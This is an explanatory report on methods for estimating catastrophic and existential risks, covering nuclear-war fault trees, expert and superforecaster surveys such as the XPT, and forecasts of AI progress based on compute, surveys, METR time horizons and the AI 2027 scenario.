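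For human-made risks, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer only a rough comparison. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the loosest upper limit on the annual risk from natural causes.

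### Breaking a nuclear war into steps

Fault trees are a more systematic way to estimate the risk of nuclear war than a president's impression. Engineers developed them to study how complicated systems fail. An analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards through the events that could cause it. If several independent events must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of the events is enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

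*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to model one route to war, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and fire back. In the American system, a warning from one type of sensor leads officers to hold a first conference. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the warning, they hold a more serious conference. If they are still confident, they brief the president, who has at most about half an hour to decide. Between 1977 and 1983, there were 43 to 255 first-level conferences a year, but no more than two second-level conferences in any year.

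In a much simplified version of the calculation, two false alarms a year reach the second level, one in 30 of those reaches the president, and he would launch in response to one in ten of the alarms that reach him. The chance of war is then 2 × 1/30 × 1/10 = 0.67% a year. If false alarms during a crisis add another 0.3%, the total is about 1%.

Some of these steps have never happened, so their probabilities are hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues begin by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then update using the historical record. If none of n alarms has led to the next step, the average estimate of the chance that the next alarm will is 1/(n + 2). After 28 harmless alarms, this gives the 1 in 30 used above. With no alarms, it gives 50%, which reflects ignorance rather than evidence of danger.

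Because many inputs were uncertain, Barrett and colleagues gave each one a range and ran 10,000 simulations. The mean chance of an inadvertent nuclear war was 2% a year and the median was 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the mean falls to 1%. The top of the range looks doubtful, because at 7% a year the chance of going 40 years without such a war would be about 5%. At 2% a year that chance is 45%, so 40 years without one is weak evidence against the mean estimate.

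Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong answer when failures share a cause. If two sensors each give a false warning on one day in 1,000, their false warnings would coincide by chance on one day in a million. But if somebody loads a training tape that affects both sensors on one day in 10,000, false warnings will coincide about 100 times as often. Operators have caused a false alarm by loading a training tape at the wrong time. Bayesian networks, a more flexible relative of fault trees, can allow for shared causes, but Beard and colleagues found no study that had applied one directly to existential risk.

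Even people who use the same model can reach very different estimates. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both were the product of the chance of a laboratory infection and the chance that it would escape and spread, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

The US Congress asked for a study of how well such methods work for nuclear risks. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), written in response, identified seven classes of scenario that could lead to nuclear war, including escalation from a smaller conflict and unauthorised launch. An analyst who leaves out any class will underestimate the total probability, and Barrett and colleagues modelled only one. The classes also overlap, since an accident can mislead a leader, for example, and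 the analyst therefore can't simply add up their probabilities.

A National Academies committee concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, and that the policy relevance of an overall estimate is "unclear". It was more positive about smaller questions, such as how often to inspect a nuclear facility. It also found that relative risks may be more useful to a decision maker than absolute ones.

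Barrett and colleagues used their model of false alarms to study what would happen if missile submarines stayed far from the other country's coasts, giving leaders more time to identify a false alarm. They estimated that the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if both countries credibly did this, and to 0.5% if only one did. The same doubtful assumptions affect all three figures, so their errors partly cancel when an official compares them. A defence ministry could reasonably use the model to choose between precautions while putting little trust in the 0.9%.

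### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

An estimate from a fault tree or a power law is only the chance of disaster if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first term is the chance of catastrophe given in the argument, multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

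Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The case where the report is sound contributes 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report's whole approach is wrong, so more precise calculations would hardly help.

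A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is seriously flawed is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They suggest assessing the theory, the model built from it and the calculations separately. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate and the other two have 99% each, the whole argument has a 97.9% chance of being sound. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

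The formula matters most for extremely small estimates. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating, some people feared that it could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The collider may well be safe, but no human argument is reliable enough to support that number. The same is true of the exponential curve's estimate of one in 10^110. If there is even a 10% chance that the power law is right, the chance of a billion deaths is at least 10% × 1% = 0.1% per century.

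When an estimate is an ordinary probability, a flaw in the argument behind it could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as higher. Ord and colleagues point out that an estimate of one in a billion, however, has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Some doubt will always remain, but a second, independent argument can reduce it. If that argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term in the example shrinks to one in a billion. An official who receives a very low estimate should therefore ask for a different argument from different people, instead of a more exact version of the first.

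The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. Nobody can calculate it, because it depends on reasoning that nobody has thought of. Someone who wants to stop a project can make almost anything look dangerous by choosing a high value. The formula is most useful for showing how much a reassuring estimate depends on the argument behind it.

### Asking people directly

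Analysts have no long record of engineered diseases or hostile AI to extrapolate from, and they disagree about the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, so most published figures are opinions. For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford for their best guesses of the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 19% for all causes combined. For individual causes, the medians included 5% for weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, 5% for superintelligent AI, 2% for an engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear war and 0.05% for a natural pandemic.

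Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes probably worry about them more than most people do. The answers also look odd together. The median chance that AI would kill at least a billion people was 5%, the same as the median chance that it would kill everyone, which implies no chance that AI would kill a billion people and leave survivors.

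The people who know most about a hazard may refuse to estimate its probability. When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, some disputed that it could ever happen. Beard and colleagues describe how he asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one expert still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it in time. Manheim got useful answers, but the experts would not let him quote them because they feared for their reputations.

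The best-known individual estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at 1 in 6. He estimated the chance at 1 in 10 from AI, about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. He meant these figures to be right only to an order of magnitude, and he assumed that people will take the risks more seriously in future. The figure for natural pandemics is well below the upper limit implied by humanity's survival so far, but no similar check exists for the larger figures, which make up nearly all of the total.

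### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to improve on guesses like these by having people debate their forecasts. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though some of its other posts reverse the two numbers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

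The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more for coming close. If the experts' median was 6%, a guess of 5% would earn more than a guess of 1%. The organisers also offered prizes for persuasive written arguments.

Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard, but it rewards them for knowing other people's opinions, which may be wrong about the risk. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the Institute, points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

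The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from natural events such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.09% |
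| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Most of the figures come from Hadshar and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts' figures for nuclear and natural catastrophes come from a summary on the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023).

The main tournament included some questions about disease. But the Institute used a separate survey to ask how likely engineered or natural pathogens were to cause a catastrophe or extinction, because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. In the answers collected after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. For natural pathogens, the figures were 1% and 0.0018%. The experts, by contrast, thought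 engineered pathogens were more likely than natural ones to cause a catastrophe.

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural events other than disease at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 1.8 million a year. That is below even the strictest survival limit of 1 in 870,000 a year. Their 1% forecast for all causes is about 1 in 7,800 a year, roughly twice the loosest limit on natural risk, so it is plausible only if most of the danger is human-made.

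The superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural events add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% forecast for extinction from any cause. Medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total, and forecasters may have allowed for causes that nobody listed. But an official who divided a budget according to the separate forecasts would ignore more than half of the risk that the same people reported.

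The organisers had hoped four months of argument would bring the groups together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, when the Institute contacted some participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most still did not want to change their forecasts.

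The tournament's format may be part of the explanation. One superforecaster complained that having 59 questions left too little time for the main points of disagreement. Other participants said that written comments often went unanswered for a week or more and that live calls would have been better. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So the XPT is better evidence that this kind of online debate fails to change minds than that every kind of debate would fail.

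The experts were also unusual in that about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about existential risk is common in that movement. Across the tournament, people who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others. Since the evidence about nuclear weapons has little to do with the evidence about pathogens, this suggests that the forecasts partly reflect how dangerous each person thinks the world is in general.

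Whether a survey asks for odds or percentages may matter even more. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. One of the Institute's researchers, giving a personal view, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of 1,000. Anyone who commissions a survey about very small risks should ask half of the respondents for odds and half for percentages, and publish both results.

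The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk, so the participants' records give an official little help in choosing between 1% and 6%. The disagreement doesn't matter for a precaution that is worth buying even at 1%. But if a precaution is worth buying only above 3%, the official has to examine the two groups' reasons for each hazard.

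## Forecasting the progress of AI

The reasons for concern about AI this century depend largely on how soon machines will be able to do most of the work that people do, and they are stronger for someone who expects this in 2028 than for someone who expects it in 2090. Forecasters have tried to estimate the date in four ways: estimating how much computation it would take, asking AI researchers, extending trends in measured ability, and writing detailed scenarios. Their dates range from 2027 to 2116, partly because they are forecasting different events.

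### Estimating the computation required

AI has improved largely because developers train it with more computation. A forecaster can therefore estimate how much computation a very capable system would need and when a company could afford it. Ajeya Cotra did this for Open Philanthropy in 2020, basing her estimates on the human brain. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, it does about 10^24 in 32 years (10^9 seconds). An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need roughly that many operations to train, while one that had to repeat the whole evolution of animal brains would need around 10^41. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how artificial neural networks learn, and combined them with forecasts of chip prices, algorithms and company budgets. Her median date for AI that would transform the economy was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to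 about 2040.

Comparisons with the brain leave the amount of computation needed for training very uncertain, since the highest of these figures is 10^17 times the lowest. If the computation available for training grows tenfold every two years, a requirement 1,000 times larger delays the forecast date by six years. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. This is 20 times the figure for a human lifetime, yet GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs.

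More recent models no longer use the brain as a reference point and instead measure progress in effective compute, which combines additional computation with better algorithms. If a new system uses twice as much computation as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, METR counts a fourfold increase. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses effective compute to forecast when AI will reach the "automated coder" stage, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The group first defined the requirement for this stage as a time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that this method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether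 any does.

The required time horizon is therefore still a matter of judgement. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also assumed that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. At that pace, the cut alone removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3) and brings the date forward by about six months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that these changes, along with some newer data, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

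In August the group added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", meaning how much faster AI makes programmers. The group prefers the second, which extrapolates the gain above normal speed. If programmers now work twice as fast as they would without AI, the gain is 1. If the gain doubled every six months, it would reach 16 in two years, and programmers would work 17 times as fast as they would without AI.

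### Asking AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, took place in October 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

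Other respondents were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the gap of nearly 70 years between the two forecasts is hard to justify. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for it. The occupation question came after several questions about particular jobs, including one in which respondents had to name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. This may have made it easier to imagine jobs that are hard to automate.

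The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50%, and others gave the chance for fixed years, such as 20 years ahead. For the task question, the forecast year for a 50% chance was 2040 (17 years away) with the first form and 2057 (34 years away) with the second. A ministry that commissioned only one version would have missed this difference.

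Opinion can also change quickly. The 50% date for the task question moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, and then to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT. A survey from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers believe now.

LEAP surveyed its panel about general AI in April and May 2026. It defined general AI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by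 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. If that chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

The same survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, using a ten-level scale on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The survey closed six months before some of the strongest evidence that AI progress has accelerated appeared, so these answers may be out of date.

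### The length of task an AI can complete

Time horizons allow forecasters to extrapolate from measurements instead of opinions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and, for most tasks, uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve on which the chance of success, P, falls as tasks get longer:

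P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

An AI's chance of completing a task can be modelled as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours. The longest 50% horizon reported by the newsletter Understanding AI was 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. If both belong to similar systems, the ratio of eight between them implies β = ln 4 ÷ ln 8 = 0.67. With the same β, an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 82% chance of completing a 4-hour task and a 28% chance of completing a 160-hour one.

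A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works alone. AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster. The person whose time METR measures is more like a new contractor than an employee who already knows the project.

METR's earlier set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported results from a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

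AI time horizons have recently grown faster than METR's first estimate, in March 2025, of a doubling every seven months. Early in 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*). Weeks before the year ended, the longest measured horizon was already about twice that.

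This projection assumes a horizon of 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and counts a month's work as 160 hours, so the horizon has to double twice to reach a month. It would do so in June 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in January 2028 if each takes 7 months. The starting point is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found that differences between the people who timed the tasks could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The table shows how both uncertainties affect the date.

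| Doubling time | True horizon now 92 hours | 40 hours | 17 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | February 2027 | June 2027 | November 2027 |
| 7 months | May 2027 | January 2028 | October 2028 |
| 12 months | September 2027 | November 2028 | February 2030 |

If a month means 30 days of 24 hours, as in the OECD's scenarios, the middle date in the top row moves from June 2027 to February 2028. Reaching 80% reliability takes three more doublings if the ratio of eight still holds, which adds almost 11 months at the fastest pace. An official who reads that AI will "do a month's work by 2027" should ask how many hours are in that month and how often the AI will succeed.

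The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But the choice of tasks can change it more. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same AI systems.

Even if the doubling time is constant, some doublings can be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether there is a similarly easy stretch, or a hard one, between week-long and year-long tasks.

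### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, combines such trends into a story about a fictional company that concentrates on building AI to speed up AI research. As AI becomes able to complete longer coding tasks, it takes over programming early in 2027. Faster programming speeds up research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. By the end of that year, the company has superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything.

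The scenario contains dated figures, which the OECD's scenarios mostly lack, so the AI Futures Project could grade its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the numerical predictions for 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had AI reaching 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

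The 65% depends on the method of averaging. It is an average over categories, used because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computation, which was mostly on pace. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The grade for time horizons depends on a correction. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace on the originally published graph, which contained an error.

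The assessment converted the grade into a date by stretching the scenario's timetable. In the scenario, the move from automated coding to superintelligence occurred between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The assessment then allowed for slower growth in computation and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

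Using early results to update a scenario is reasonable when its early steps resemble its later ones, but those of *AI 2027* don't. Its predictions for 2025 were mostly about benchmarks, money and computer chips, which could be forecast by extending existing trends. The leap it predicts for 2027 depends on AI speeding up AI research, and accurate predictions for 2025 are only weak evidence that this will happen.

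### When AI speeds up AI research

Until recently people did almost all AI research, so past trends reflect a workforce that grew through hiring. If AI does more of the research, each improvement may bring the next one sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into stages: better AI does more research work, this work increases the total research effort, and the greater effort produces better AI. Progress accelerates only if the loop as a whole is strong enough. For example, more research work may achieve little if researchers run out of computers for experiments.

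The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

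Outsiders can't fully check how much AI R&D at Anthropic has accelerated. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks.

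*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if the finding is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Let c be the growth rate of effective compute from additional computation and s the growth rate from better software. To double total growth while c stays the same, software growth must rise from s to 2(c + s) − c, or c + 2s. That is three times the old rate if c and s are equal, and 2.5 times if s is twice c.

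Software progress needs both researchers and computers. If it is proportional to the square root of each, tripling it with the same computers takes nine times as much research labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much. She raises this to about ten because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Anthropic employees informally report about 12.

The match with the employees' reports is weaker support than it seems, because people judge their own speed badly. In METR's randomised trial of AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't make people better at judging how much AI changes their speed.

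Forecasters who extrapolate a trend risk counting the same acceleration twice. The 3.6-month doubling time already reflects recent models, some of which AI helped to build, so it would usually be a mistake to halve it because METR found that the pace of progress has doubled.

The forecast depends on whether the acceleration continues. On a logarithmic graph, a single jump to a faster pace gives a steeper straight line, while a feedback loop that gets stronger gives a curve that bends upwards. One year of data can't reliably distinguish them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. He thinks Anthropic's internal models rule out a single jump.

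The choice of curve, which makes little difference for near targets, greatly affects forecasts for distant ones. Extending the 40-hour horizon to a year's work, or 2,000 hours, takes 5.6 doublings. At a constant 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon reaches that length in July 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as the OECD assumed in its fastest scenario, the date is March 2028, and if each takes 10% more, it is January 2029. Continuing the 10% acceleration would produce infinitely many doublings within 36 months (3.6 ÷ 0.1), which is impossible. The acceleration must therefore stop before then, but the formula can't be used to predict when.

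Davidson thinks METR's finding makes a continuing acceleration moderately more likely. AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computers, which counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage could still slow progress later. He thinks the finding is stronger evidence that AI will soon automate all AI research than it is that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

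On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR's figures would put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times, five months ahead of the group's original scenario, *AI 2027*. The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

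METR's finding surprised other specialists too. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In METR's 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast as in 2018–2024 over some two-year period before 2029. The median expert estimate was 20%, and the median superforecaster estimate was 8%. A doubling at one company makes 8% look low, but it doesn't settle the question, because it covers only that company and was measured against a later baseline.

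### How the forecasts have turned out

Forecasters have predicted AI's performance on benchmarks more accurately than its effects. In a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Half thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the results, as reported by Epoch AI.

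| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
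| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and those for SWE-bench and OSWorld were within 13 percentage points. The forecast for Cybench was the furthest off among the benchmarks. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their systems look like hacking tools.

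The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, while the actual total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also underestimated growth. They assumed revenue would double or triple, and it grew 4.8 times. Even tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

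The same group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which OpenAI then did. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores no more accurately than people who expected such machines later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive, because only one of them thinks the scores measure progress towards it. Accuracy on benchmarks therefore gives policy makers little reason to prefer one forecaster's date for general AI to another's.

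LEAP's forecasts of time horizons have already fallen behind. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos. If the 50% horizon is still eight times the 80% horizon, the 50% horizon of a working week (40 hours) in November implies an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. On that basis the 80% horizon will pass eight hours early in 2027, while the median expert expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028.

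The most striking surprise has come in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues reported that in 2025 LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that somebody would solve a Millennium Prize problem with substantial help from AI by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these famous problems. Solving one was also among only six tasks, out of 39, that respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave AI less than a 50% chance of doing within ten years. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

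The proof alone doesn't resolve LEAP's question, because the answer also depends on whether AI's help was substantial. The question was about solving the problem, so it doesn't depend on the prize, which the Clay Institute awards no sooner than two years after publication. If AI's help was substantial, the three forecasts get Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. These shouldn't count as three separate errors, because a single proof decides all of them.

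One such outcome can't show that the experts were badly calibrated, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the panel is well calibrated and that it underestimates AI so much that events it gives a 10% chance happen 30% of the time. The proof is three times as likely in the second case, so the official should raise the probability of that case from 50% to 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the panel is well calibrated.

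Even this is too harsh if the official chose the question because its outcome was surprising. If a panel gives 20 unrelated events a 10% chance each and is perfectly calibrated, the probability that at least one happens is 88% (1 − 0.9^20). A fair test would count every event to which the experts gave about a 10% chance, including those that didn't happen.

The stronger evidence for a general bias is that forecasters repeatedly erred in the same direction. They also underestimated Cybench scores, revenue, time horizons and AI's help with weapons, and participants in the XPT underestimated AI's progress on several benchmarks. These errors are related, because one unexpectedly fast period of progress could have caused many of them, and forecasters overestimated some results, such as those on SWE-bench. Still, an official who receives a new median forecast from such a panel has good reason to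 plan for AI abilities to arrive somewhat earlier than the forecast date.

### From benchmark scores to effects in the world

The same official should be more cautious about assuming that the effects will arrive on the same schedule. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and answers that a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people, knowledge of earlier work, and results that are hard to score. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the systems were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard that Epoch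 expects of an employee.

In OpenAI's own research, AI agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. That implies a 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) of less than four hours on this work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

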